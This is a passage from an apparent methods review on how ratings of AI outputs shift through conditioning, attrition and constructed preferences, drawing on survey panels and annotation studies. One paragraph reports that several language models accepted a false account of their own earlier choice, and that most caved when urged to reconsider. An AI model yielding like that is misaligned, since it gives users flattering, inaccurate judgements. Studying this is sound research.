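The diagnostics above use numbers to infer a change of standard. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings and also asked people for their reasons. Eight participants used a browser extension for two weeks. When they discussed one of nine everyday topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, with a chatbot, the extension asked them to rate the conversation on five-point scales. If they later opened an email on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation, the extension showed them the conversation again and asked whether they would now rate it differently. Participants rated 71 of the 182 recorded conversations a second time, on average 44 hours after the first.

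| Rating | Number changed | Raised | Lowered | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | +0.21 |

(A higher harmfulness rating is less favourable.)

People mostly became more critical, but the statistical evidence is weak. Only the change in trust was significant (p = 0.045), and with five ratings to test, one result at that level by chance isn't surprising. The p-values are also hard to reconcile with the counts. If 29 independent ratings all changed in the same direction, the p-value would be far below the 0.068 reported for clarity. The tests presumably used far fewer data points, perhaps one per participant, which would be reasonable because ratings from the same eight people aren't independent.

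In the interviews, participants described different kinds of change. One had confidently passed on a chatbot's description of a workplace policy, then lowered her rating when a colleague told her the policy no longer applied. This is a clear case of alpha change. Another raised his scores for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the subject. A third followed a recipe that had looked fine and found parts of it confusing, although she hadn't rated that conversation in the study. She also said that the repeated surveys had made her notice how readily chatbots agree with their users, and she became more sceptical of their praise. That sounds like a new standard, and it counts as conditioning because the surveys produced it.

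No comparison group rated the conversations again without a reminder, so we can't tell how many of the changes were noise. Asking people whether they would now answer differently may also encourage them to do so. Gebreegziabher's team acknowledge that hindsight bias could explain some revisions. The study shows that a first rating can miss things that people discover when they act on an answer, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

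### Preferences constructed on request

So far we have assumed that the rater had a judgement at the first wave that could change. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is often untrue. They draw on Converse, a political scientist who found in 1964 that on several issues, people's answers to the same question, asked months apart, were close to random. He concluded that many had no opinion and answered anyway, and researchers now call such answers non-attitudes. Psychologists have since argued that people also construct many preferences when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind.

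To see whether this happens with AI outputs, Ghafouri's team examined 44 cases in which a person had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They attributed four to problems with the task, such as careless reading, and only one to a genuine but unsettled view. In one of the constructed cases, a rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer can seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may have noticed a different quality each time.

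Wording had large effects too. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

These results don't show that most ratings reflect no real preference. The researchers picked the 44 cases because they were inconsistent, and they inferred what each rater was thinking mainly from the content of the exchange. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another.

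One reply is that a judgement can be a tendency. A rater who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A. If that rate falls to 40% and stays there, something about her has changed, even though she never had a fixed answer. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this account fits many constructed preferences. They don't think it fits when the rater has no view at all, or when her answers depend on features that a model shouldn't learn from, such as the order of the options.

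Their data on harmful requests count against another reply, that inconsistency averages out over many raters. The less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The two groups judge differently, but these results don't show which is right. Part of the gap may arise because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

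### Choice blindness

Some evidence for constructed preferences comes from experiments in which people defend a choice they didn't make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people online to compare pairs of AI responses. Each made 20 choices and explained ten of them on separate pages that showed the response they had supposedly chosen. On four of those pages, Wu secretly swapped in the rejected response. Participants objected in 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

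In one trial, a participant picked an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

But only 42 of the 200 explanations (21%) drew on the substituted response in this way. Another 69 (34.5%) matched the response the participant had originally chosen, and 71 (35.5%) were too vague to match either. So some participants remembered their reasons, even though they didn't mention the switch. Others may have noticed something odd and kept quiet, since nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

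Wu argues that such hidden awareness makes no difference, since a developer records only the choice and a silent rater leaves a wrong label in the data. This isn't convincing, because in ordinary work nobody swaps the responses, and the developer stores the original choice before asking for an explanation. Failing to notice a swap doesn't make that choice wrong. Presenting the same pair again later would better test whether the choice was arbitrary, but Wu leaves this for future research.

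The pairs may also have been closely matched, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People are better at noticing swaps when they already have views. Wu cites a study of moral attitudes in which participants detected between a third and a half of the swaps. The experiment still gives us reason to doubt people's explanations, including those of raters who say why they changed a score, because they may have made up a plausible reason afterwards.

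Replacing people with language models doesn't avoid the problem. Wu calmly told fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 that they had chosen the response they had actually rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. In another condition, Wu described the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, and the thirteen models with clean data gave in at a median rate of 91%.

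### Training on swapped choices

Wu then tested how much wrong labels harm a reward model. Using a public dataset of 160,800 choices between responses, Wu reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels and trained reward models of two sizes on the results. The reward margin is the average difference between the scores the model gives to the preferred and rejected responses. The smaller model's margin fell by half when about 16% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's when about 33% were wrong. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, hardly changed when few labels were wrong. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% wrong labels and by 4.5 points with 30%.

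The standard formula explains much of this difference. If 95% of raters prefer A to B, the margin between the rewards for A and B should be ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. Reversing 16.3% of the labels at random lowers A's win rate to 80% (0.95 × 0.837 + 0.05 × 0.163) and the margin to 1.4. The margin has halved, but the model is just as accurate at identifying the better response, because A still scores higher.

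Where the errors fall matters more. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest left it mostly intact. This is worrying because people are also least consistent on close calls. When Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses, the benefit shrank as the share of wrong labels grew, and at 50% it disappeared. Even then, the reward model's scores for the selected responses kept rising as the number of candidates increased.

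The training experiment shows that a developer can't rely on a reward model's accuracy to tell whether raters had settled preferences. To find that out, the developer needs raters to judge the same things more than once. The human experiment didn't measure what share of real labels is wrong, so the 91% of swaps that went unnoticed is not a label error rate.

Two ratings are too few to distinguish a lasting change of judgement from the lack of any settled judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues treat stability over time as one mark of a genuine preference, but by that test alone, a rater who changes her mind appears never to have had a genuine preference. A developer therefore needs several ratings from each rater both before and after the intervention.

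## How rating once changes later ratings

Repeated ratings from the same person help a developer tell settled judgements from passing ones, but each round may also influence the next. This effect, called conditioning, can look the same in the data as a real change of mind.

### The rating she would otherwise have given

Conditioning is a causal effect, so its definition compares two possible ratings by the same person at the same time:

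conditioning = her rating at wave 2 after taking part in wave 1 − the rating she would have given at wave 2 without taking part in wave 1

A developer can record only one of these ratings for each rater. They can still estimate the average effect for a group, either by randomly choosing who rates at wave 1 or by comparing returning raters with new ones.

The definition splits the change in a returning rater's score into two parts. The first is the difference between her wave-1 score and the score she would have given at wave 2 without the earlier round. In a large group, random inconsistency mostly cancels out, so this part is genuine change. The rest is conditioning. In the constructed example from the first section, the stayers' average rose from 5.3 to 5.6. If they would have averaged 5.4 at wave 2 without having rated before, 0.1 points of the rise are genuine and 0.2 are conditioning.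 If they would have averaged 5.7, the genuine change is 0.4 and conditioning lowered their average by 0.1. Their recorded scores are the same in both cases, so those scores can't show which one is correct.

The size of the effect depends on what raters did in the earlier wave and how long ago they did it. Scoring ten answers a year ago will probably change a rater less than scoring 2,000 last week. Warren and Halpern-Manners (2012), in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, point out that social scientists usually assume the effect is zero, and argue that they should worry about it more.

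Hillygus and Snell distinguish conditioning that changes the person from conditioning that changes only what the person reports. Suppose an interface asks for a written explanation whenever a rater marks one answer as "much better". The rater's judgement changes if she comes to care more about accuracy, but only her reports change if she starts clicking "slightly better" to avoid the writing. The developer could fix the change in reports by asking for an explanation every time or never.

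### Memory, practice, attention, shortcuts and familiarity

Raters who repeat a score they remember can hide real change. If new guidelines would lower an output's score by one point, but 30% of raters repeat their old score from memory, the average will fall by only 0.7 points. Remembered scores matter less when the outputs are new, though a rater may still recall roughly how generous she was.

Practice can also change how raters score new outputs. Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2022) distinguish familiarity with the survey process from familiarity with the content of the questions. For a rater, the process includes the interface and the meaning of each point on the scale, while the content might be medical advice or Python code. Practice should make raters faster and may make their ratings more similar, but it can raise or lower the average rating. A rater who learns to spot invented references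 will give lower scores to outputs that contain them, and one who learns that the guidelines allow a model to refuse dangerous requests will give those refusals higher scores.

Experience may also affect how candid people are. Halpern-Manners's 2013 dissertation, *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys* (which has the same title as the review), suggests that people become more trusting after an interview proves harmless, and that a question can make them realise their answer is unusual or embarrassing, so they give a more acceptable one next time. A rater who has become more trusting might be franker about poor answers, and one who finds her own ratings embarrassing might become stricter about offensive answers, even if neither has changed her opinion of them.

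Being asked about a topic can make people pay more attention to it. Hillygus and Snell cite a study by Clausen, who found that people interviewed before the 1964 US election were more likely to report afterwards that they had voted. He attributed seven percentage points to the earlier interview. This attention probably makes raters more critical of faults they had overlooked, like the participant in Gebreegziabher's study who began to notice how readily chatbots agreed with her. It could also make them appreciate overlooked strengths more.

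Some people put less effort into a task when they repeat it. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, which describes an Austrian election panel with up to 23 waves, tested for this using failed attention checks, "don't know" answers, very fast responses and identical answers to every question in a grid. A developer could track similar signs in raters. Shortcuts tend to shrink the measured difference between models. If the better model wins 70% of careful comparisons, and a fifth of choices become random clicks, its win rate drops to 66% (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50%).

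The Austrian panel had no independent samples of newcomers, so the researchers compared people who had completed different numbers of waves. This comparison could miss a decline in effort, because careless people may be more likely to leave early.

Finally, raters get used to a style. They may find a chatbot's jokes charming in the first conversation and tiresome by the twentieth, while a plain answer that seemed cold at first may come to seem efficient. Familiarity would then lower scores for the more striking style and raise them for the plainer one.

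Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, and their effects on the average may cancel out.

### Repeat interviews in the General Social Survey

Some of the clearest evidence comes from the General Social Survey, a large US study of attitudes that began interviewing the same people every two years in 2006. Halpern-Manners compared the 2008 answers of 1,536 people who had first taken part in 2006 with those of 1,581 first-time participants. He included only people who completed at least two interviews, so that both groups were willing to come back. Both groups answered in the same year, so news events can't explain a difference between them.

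He tested 297 questions. If an earlier interview made no difference, about 15 questions should have shown a difference at the 0.05 level by chance, and about three at the 0.01 level. He found 35 and 21. After a correction designed to keep false alarms to about a tenth of the findings, 18 differences remained. They include:

| In 2008 | Interviewed before | First interview |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to give information about their phone | 1.2% | 7.9% |
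| Refused to report their income | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Thought public assistance for Black Americans was about right | 53.5% | 43.6% |
| Agreed that people have a right to make hateful speeches in public | 67.1% | 60.8% |
| Average length of interview | 109.7 minutes | 115.0 minutes |

The lower refusal rates fit with people becoming more trusting. The shorter interviews might reflect practice or a wish to finish sooner. Repeat participants also reported more adults and visitors in their households, which Halpern-Manners attributes to trust and a better understanding of the questions. He doubts that they were trying to save effort, since reporting an extra person adds little to the length of the interview.

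Being interviewed before may also have improved some factual answers. When asked about the source of radioactivity, 84.8% of people who had been interviewed before answered correctly, compared with 79.4% of newcomers, but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hillygus and Snell conclude from other research that conditioning has strong effects on political knowledge and limited effects on attitudes. The ten-point difference on public assistance suggests that conditioning can sometimes affect attitudes substantially too.

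These people had two years to forget their first interview, whereas raters often return within days. In a separate experiment with an internet panel whose members returned after a month or a year, Halpern-Manners found that conditioning tended to be strongest when the surveys were close together. It was also stronger for questions about past events that are hard to recall on the spot. Ratings of AI outputs could therefore show larger effects than the General Social Survey, though a rating task differs from an interview in too many ways to predict the size of those effects from the survey figures.

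Other panels show little sign of a problem. Members of the British Election Study's internet panel who took part in all 16 waves would have spent more than five hours answering its questions. Mellon's *How Fresh Is the British Election Study Internet Panel?* compares the full wave 16 sample of 37,959 people with 18,217 people whom the pollster YouGov had drawn without regard to whether they had taken part before. The results were nearly identical. Labour, for example, had 14.1% of voting intentions in the full sample and 14.3% among the 18,217.

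This is a weak test of conditioning. The "fresh" sample included people who happened to have taken part in earlier waves, and it made up nearly half of the full sample it was compared with. That overlap between the samples would by itself roughly halve any difference between the fresh sample and everyone else. The result is more reassuring about the panel's overall estimates, which is what Mellon set out to check.

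### Unemployment at the first and eighth interviews

The US government measures unemployment with the Current Population Survey, which interviews a household once a month for four months, pauses for eight months, and then interviews it monthly for four more. In any month, some households are giving their first interview and others their eighth. Chance determines when a household enters, so the groups should give nearly the same results.

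Between July 2001 and April 2018, the average unemployment rate was 6.8% among people at their first interview and 5.9% among those at their eighth. The share of adults who had a job or were looking for one was 66.0% at the first interview and 64.3% at the eighth.

Halpern-Manners and Warren (2012), in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Studies*, examined household heads who entered the survey between January 2007 and June 2010. They compared the same people's answers across months, and compared people who were at different interviews. They found considerable evidence that conditioning lowers the official unemployment rate, mainly because people remove themselves from the labour force. A person without a job generally has to be looking for one to count as unemployed. If seven people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed, the rate is 7%. If one of them no longer reports looking for work,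 six of 99 are unemployed and the rate falls to 6.1%, although nobody has found a job.

However, selection explains part of the gap between interviews. Using data from 2003 to 2019, Cai and Baker found that people who were unemployed or outside the labour force at one interview were considerably more likely to be missing at the next. When unemployed people drop out, the unemployment rate among those who remain falls even if nobody changes an answer. Bernhardt, Munro and Wolcott (2022) found that selective response has also lowered the share of the sample that is in the labour force, especially since 2010.

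Cai and Baker estimate that missing interviews and incomplete survey coverage together may lower the national unemployment rate by about 0.7 points. That is large enough to rule out attributing the whole 0.9-point difference between the first and eighth interviews to the effect of being interviewed. Subtracting 0.7 from 0.9 would not isolate conditioning, however, because the national rate combines people at all eight interviews and incomplete coverage affects the first interview too.

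Halpern-Manners and Warren used two comparisons because each avoids a problem the other has. Following the same people over time avoids comparing those who stay with those who leave, but some of the people followed will really have found work or given up looking. Comparing people at different interviews in the same month removes the effect of the economy, but those at earlier interviews include people who will later drop out.

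A developer who compares raters of different tenure will face the same ambiguity.

### Annotators before and after practice

Studies of annotators give more direct evidence about the effects of practice. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) recruited ten experts (psychologists and communication specialists) and fifteen non-experts (teachers, parents and adolescents) to label AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. For each dialogue, annotators chose from 20 influence techniques, such as flattery, and described the influencer's intentions, the teenager's reaction and the possible consequences of giving in.

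Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 174 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch. The time per dialogue fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes between the first and last rounds. Annotators also got faster during the middle round, when every dialogue was new to them, so remembering the original 30 can't fully explain the speedup.

| | Experts, first round | Experts, last round | Non-experts, first round | Non-experts, last round |
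|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 0.383 | 0.405 | 0.290 | 0.286 |
| Techniques per dialogue | 2.06 | 2.29 | 2.68 | 2.51 |
| Consequences per dialogue | 2.28 | 3.27 | 2.45 | 2.51 |

(Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does.)

Experts listed an average of one more consequence per dialogue than before, while non-experts listed hardly any more. Agreement on techniques rose slightly among experts, but the rise across all annotators, from 0.319 to 0.327, was not statistically significant.

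The total number of technique labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, yet annotators kept only about 65% of their earlier labels for the average technique. They applied "liking" 25% less often and "labelling" 46% more often, and the most common substitution was from "liking" to "labelling". Markiewicz and colleagues think annotators were replacing a broad, intuitive category with a more specific one. Random inconsistency could explain many of the individual changes, but it is less likely to explain why so many went in the same direction.

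It is harder to tell whether the later labels were better, because the dialogues have no answer key. Annotators reported feeling more competent and confident, but they also found the last round about a fifth more demanding and rated their own performance lower. The researchers suggest that learning made them more aware of their mistakes. Fatigue after four weeks of labelling would be a simpler explanation.

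The researchers also used each set of labels to teach language models the task. They measured the overlap between a model's techniques and the annotators' by dividing the number that both listed by the number that either listed. When DeepSeek-V3.2 received 30 labelled dialogues as examples, its overlap was 0.521 with first-round labels and 0.536 with last-round labels. For a smaller Llama model trained on the labels, overlap rose from 0.268 to 0.275. These gains are small, and there was no clear difference when the researchers counted techniques chosen by at least two of the five annotators instead of at least three.

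A more serious problem is that the test labels came from the same annotators' middle round. By then, they had attended a question-and-answer session about the task, held after the first round. The last-round labels may match the test labels better because the annotators had settled into shared habits, correct or not.

All 25 annotators practised, and no group labelled the 30 dialogues only at the end, so the study can't separate the effect of practice from that of the question session or of seeing the same dialogues twice. It still gives good evidence that annotators work differently after labelling 200 dialogues, particularly if they started as experts.

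### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

Ratings may also change because raters get used to the model. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the same Llama model. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and eager to form a relationship and others formal and distant, and left one version unadjusted. Participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 after every conversation, and 91% of those who had at least one conversation stayed to the end.

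At the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the formal versions rose by 0.19. Participants found the two about equally helpful throughout.

Attachment to the warm chatbots grew even as people enjoyed them less. Every Friday, participants reported how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Sadness averaged six points higher with the warm versions than with the formal ones. It rose in all groups by about 1.9 points a week, somewhat faster with the warmer versions. Over the same period, participants felt less understood by the chatbot.

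These changes might come from talking to the chatbot or from answering the same questions repeatedly. Random assignment helps to separate the two, because every group answered the questions equally often. If repeated asking raises everyone's engagement ratings by 0.19 points per session, the formal versions gained no real appeal and the warm ones lost 0.36 points per session. If it lowers everyone's ratings by 0.17 points per session, the warm versions lost nothing and the formal ones gained 0.36. In both cases the gap between them narrows by 0.36 points per session, which accounts for its fall from 11 points to four.

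The narrowing gap is therefore good evidence of habituation to the AI, provided that being asked affects both groups equally. It may not do so exactly, because a daily question about how engaging the chatbot is could lead people to notice that a warm chatbot's warmth is formulaic, which wouldn't happen with a formal one. Bored participants might also drift towards the middle of the scale, which would shrink any difference between groups. A general drift is less likely, though, because the warm versions also scored about 14 points higher on a weekly question about whether the chatbot was more like a friend than a tool, and that difference didn't change significantly over the month.

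The trends within each group are much less certain. Sadness rose in every group, possibly because of the conversations, being asked about sadness every Friday, or the approaching end of the study. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so the approaching end probably contributed.

Besides collecting ratings, Kirk's team let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end, and 44% did. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high as in another group of 1,506 people who had talked to a chatbot only once. But the team did not assign people to the two groups at random, and the groups differed both in how often they had talked to the AI and in how often they had answered questions. To separate these two influences, researchers could have a random half of the participants talk to the chatbot every day but rate it only on the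 last day.

The distinction matters because most users read a model's outputs every day without scoring them. If ratings change because the raters have got used to the model, these users' opinions may change in the same way, but they probably won't if the change comes from the scoring itself.

### Expertise or bias

Professional raters of AI outputs have rated thousands of them and may judge quite differently than they did on their first day. Whether that is a problem depends on what the developer wants the ratings to represent.

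If the ratings should reflect trained judgement, conditioning may be what the developer wants. A programmer who has reviewed thousands of generated functions knows where to look for mistakes, so removing the effect of that experience from her scores, or replacing her with a newcomer, would make the feedback worse.

If the ratings are meant to represent ordinary users, the same change is a bias. NORC, a US survey organisation, notes that a panel can become more accurate when its members have had time to think about a topic, but less accurate when earlier surveys have changed their attitudes. In the second case, members may answer honestly but no longer represent the public. Similarly, a professional rater may mark down a phrase because she has seen it 500 times, though most users would find it pleasant.

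Some familiarity with the model can make raters more representative of people who use a product every day, because those users don't stay new for long. Kirk and colleagues argue that developers who collect preferences after single conversations will overestimate how much people like a warm style in the long run. A newcomer's rating may predict how users respond to their first conversation much better than how they respond to their twentieth. This is a reason to use raters with the kind of experience users have, not raters who have learned to avoid the explanation box or who know the guidelines by heart.

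The case for experience is also weaker if experienced raters have only learned to agree with each other. Greater agreement could mean that they all notice the same real errors, or that they have all adopted the same arbitrary rule, such as marking down any answer without headings. To tell which, the developer needs a standard that doesn't come from the raters. For code, this could be whether the program runs, and for factual answers, it could be a careful check by someone who hasn't seen the scores. If practice brings ratings closer to that standard, it is reasonable to call the change expertise. For tone or humour, the best available standard may be what users prefer, and experience may take raters further from it.

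A developer may not notice the effect of experience because it often builds up before the project begins. Hillygus and Snell raise this concern about online survey panels, whose members may have answered many similar surveys before the first wave. They note that members of YouGov's panel often know more about politics than the general population. Similarly, a person recruited from a crowdwork site may be new to the project but have rated outputs for several other companies. One more wave will probably change her very little, so the developer may find almost no conditioning between waves even if years of rating have made her quite unlike a typical user. Asking recruits how much rating work they have done would at least reveal the problem.

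Most tasks call for both kinds of judgement. For a medical answer, a developer might want experienced raters to judge whether it is correct and people who resemble patients to judge whether it is clear. This is possible if the interface has separate questions for correctness and clarity. If raters only choose which answer is better overall, experience will affect both judgements, and the developer can't keep the expertise without the bias.

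## How the loss of raters imitates a change of view

If the raters who leave a panel gave lower scores than those who stay, the average score rises even when nobody has changed their mind. In the constructed example from the first section, the loss of 400 raters adds 0.3 points to the average.

The general formula is:

shift = share of raters lost × (stayers' first average − leavers' first average) = 0.4 × (5.3 − 4.55) = 0.3

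A high dropout rate does little harm to the average if the raters who leave score like those who stay, but even a low rate can shift it substantially if their scores differ. For example, losing only 10% of a panel raises the average by 0.3 points if those raters had scored three points below the rest.

Pairwise choices shift in the same way. Suppose that stayers make up 60% of the panel and leavers 40%, and that 60% of the stayers and 35% of the leavers prefer answer B to answer A. The whole panel is evenly split (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 35% = 50%), but after the leavers have gone, 60% of the remaining raters prefer B.

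Replacing raters who leave undoes the shift only if the new raters judge as the old ones did. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators gave the same verdict on 62% of items. In the next round, a newcomer joined two of them, and agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. This made the average about 40% across all three annotators, compared with 27% for the returning pair.

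### What a comparison of stayers can show

A developer can remove this shift by comparing the stayers' second average with their first, because the leavers then count in neither figure. But the result, +0.3 in the example, describes only the stayers. If the leavers' scores would have fallen by 0.45 points had they stayed, the whole panel's average would not have moved (0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.45 = 0). This could happen if some raters left because they disliked what the new guidelines rewarded.

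Frankel and Hillygus (2013) report in *Looking Beyond Demographics* that political scientists most often analyse only the people who completed every wave. They tested how much this affects results in an online panel run by the American National Election Study, in which 32% of first-wave participants did not complete the fifth wave. They used multiple imputation, which predicts each missing answer several times from the rest of the person's record and combines the results. Among those who stayed, 48.1% were very interested in the primary elections, compared with an estimated 46.2% of the whole panel. For concern about global warming, both figures were 20.0%.

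The correction mattered more for a comparison between men and women. Among stayers, women were significantly more interested in the campaign than men, but the difference was no longer significant after the correction. So attrition can change a conclusion about how groups differ even when it barely changes the overall average. The correction works only if the leavers' records are enough to predict the answers they would have given, and that depends on why they left.

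### Why a rating is missing

Statisticians divide missing data into three classes, which Rubin introduced in 1976.

Ratings are missing completely at random if the chance that one is missing doesn't depend on the rater or the rating. For example, a mail server might fail to deliver invitations to 400 randomly chosen raters from a panel of 1,000. The remaining 600 are a random sample of the panel. Their average rating is an unbiased estimate of the whole panel's average, but it is less precise because it uses fewer ratings.

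Ratings are missing at random if the missing and recorded ratings differ but other recorded information fully explains the difference. The term is easily confused with "missing completely at random", and Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) warn in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* that researchers often misunderstand it. Suppose raters who found the task exhausting give lower scores and are less likely to return. Their ratings are missing at random if the developer asked raters about exhaustion and if leavers and stayers who gave the same answer would have scored alike at the second wave.

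Ratings are missing not at random if the chance that one is missing depends on the rating itself, even after the developer accounts for everything on record. For example, two raters might have identical records, so that nothing on record could predict which of them would leave. One grows irritated by the model's new style, would now give it a 2, and ignores the invitation for that reason. The other still likes the style and returns.

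In the constructed example, the raters who left had started 0.75 points below those who stayed, so their later ratings are not missing completely at random. The recorded data cannot show whether they are missing at random, because that depends on the missing ratings themselves.

In a small panel, departures can distort the results even when the reasons for them are unrelated to the topic. In the museum study, the loss of four people may have made resistance to AI appear to soften, though none is known to have left because of AI. Three had moved to careers outside the field and one had a family matter. To guard against this, *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* traced each participant's views from year to year. One museum director said in 2023 that museums should not integrate AI, but in 2025 called its contribution "undeniable". Attrition can't produce a reversal within one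 person, although repeated interviews might have encouraged it.

### Who leaves

Frankel and Hillygus found that people's experience of the first survey helped predict whether they would return, even after accounting for age, education and other demographic characteristics. In the election panel, people without internet at home, who had to answer through a clunky device attached to their television, were 16 percentage points more likely to drop out than otherwise similar people. Those who wrote a negative comment about the first survey and those who had joined only for the money were each 14 points more likely to drop out. In the General Social Survey, people the interviewer had rated as cooperative were 31 points less likely to drop out.

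These are correlations, and someone who complains about a survey might have left anyway. Still, adding these measures hardly changed the estimated effects of demographics, so a developer who records only age, sex and education will miss much of what predicts dropout.

Feeling burdened also predicts dropout. A review by Wagner, Leissou and colleagues, *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging*, reports a survey that asked people after the first wave how burdened they felt. Among those who felt no burden, 72% took part in the second wave, compared with 62% of those who felt a little burdened and 52% of those who felt somewhat or very burdened. Interview length predicts dropout less reliably. Some studies in the review linked longer interviews to more dropout, but in another, participation rose with length up to about two hours. So it makes sense to ask raters how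 burdensome the work feels as well as timing it.

Wagner and colleagues also cite evidence that a poor test score can deter people from coming back. A developer who shows raters how often they agree with an expert may lose the ones with low scores, and the panel's average agreement would then rise even if no one had learned anything. Dropout can also differ between the groups in an experiment. In one of the two studies in *Just the Facts* (2026), it ranged from 0.8% to 5.1% across groups.

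*Exploring Indicators of Developers' Sentiment Perceptions in Student Software Projects* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that ratings predict dropout. Participants labelled sentiment in up to four rounds, but 48 of the 81 took part only once. Among those who started in the project's first phase, each additional negative label in a person's first round cut the odds of returning by about a third. At that rate, three more negative labels would lower a 50% chance of returning to about 22%. The sample is small, but this pattern of dropout could make the labels more positive from round to round without any participant becoming more positive.

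On crowdworking platforms, retention depends heavily on study design. *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits* describes an experiment with 1,798 people on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. When the five sessions were a week apart, 80% of participants completed them all, compared with 50% when they were four weeks apart. In *A multisample demonstration of using the Prolific platform for repeated assessment*, 88% of 429 people returned after two weeks. In *Retention of participants recruited to a multi-year longitudinal study via Prolific*, 77% of 331 people returned after about a year. Nearly all of those who didn't return had stopped using the platform, since 97% of those still active came back.

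Daily work is harder to sustain. In *Daily Turking* (2021), a 31-day study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 37% of workers completed every task, though 68% completed at least three quarters. Short gaps between sessions don't guarantee good retention, since only 132 of the 1,227 attentive participants in the large kidney study completed all five sessions.

The attrition rate also depends on when researchers start counting. *Methodological considerations for behavioral studies relying on response time outcomes* reports that online studies can lose more than 75% of participants within a week, mostly between the initial screening and the end of the first session. A developer who counts only people who finished the first session would report much better retention for the same study.

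Higher pay doesn't always improve retention. The Prolific experiment found no significant difference between £6 and £9 an hour. But *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* (Auer, Behrend and colleagues, 2021) found that pay predicted attrition among 359 workers on Mechanical Turk. The results may differ partly because Prolific already has strict pay requirements.

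Previous experience on the platform was the strongest individual predictor of staying in the Prolific experiment. If raters of AI outputs behave similarly, a long-running panel will become more experienced because novices leave. This would look like conditioning, even if rating had no effect on anyone.

### Weighting the raters who remain

If a developer knows which kinds of rater tend to leave, inverse-probability weighting can partly correct for their absence. It gives more weight to returning raters who were less likely to return. The method assumes that the missing ratings are missing at random, given the characteristics used to calculate the weights.

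Suppose that, at the end of the first wave, the developer in the constructed example asked the 1,000 raters whether the task had felt manageable or exhausting, and half gave each answer. Within each group, the raters who later left had the same first-wave average as those who stayed.

| Answer at wave 1 | Raters | Returned | Weight | Mean at wave 1 | Mean of returners at wave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
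| Manageable | 500 | 450 | 1.11 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Exhausting | 500 | 150 | 3.33 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

The developer first estimates each rater's probability of returning. Here it is 450/500 = 0.9 for raters who found the task manageable and 150/500 = 0.3 for those who found it exhausting. If there are several characteristics to account for, the developer can estimate the probabilities with a logistic regression.

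Each returning rater's weight is one divided by their group's probability of returning, so it is 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 in the manageable group and 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33 in the exhausted group. After weighting, the 450 returners in the manageable group count as 500 people and the 150 in the exhausted group also count as 500, which restores the original balance.

The developer then multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results and divides by the sum of the weights. The unweighted average at the second wave is 5.6, but the weighted average is (500 × 5.9 + 500 × 4.7) / 1,000 = 5.3. Weighting reduces the apparent rise since the first wave from 0.6 points to 0.3.

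The weighted change matches the change among stayers only because both groups rose by the same amount. If the manageable group had risen by 0.2 points and the exhausted group by 0.6, the stayers' average change would still be 0.3 (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6), but the weighted change would be 0.4.

To check the weights, the developer can apply them to the returners' first-wave scores. The result should match the original average of 5.0. It does here, but this doesn't show that the weights are right for the second wave. Suppose the 350 exhausted raters who left had come to like the outputs less and would now average 4.0, not 4.7. The true average for the whole panel would be about 5.06, so nearly all of the remaining rise would not be real, and the first-wave check would not detect this.

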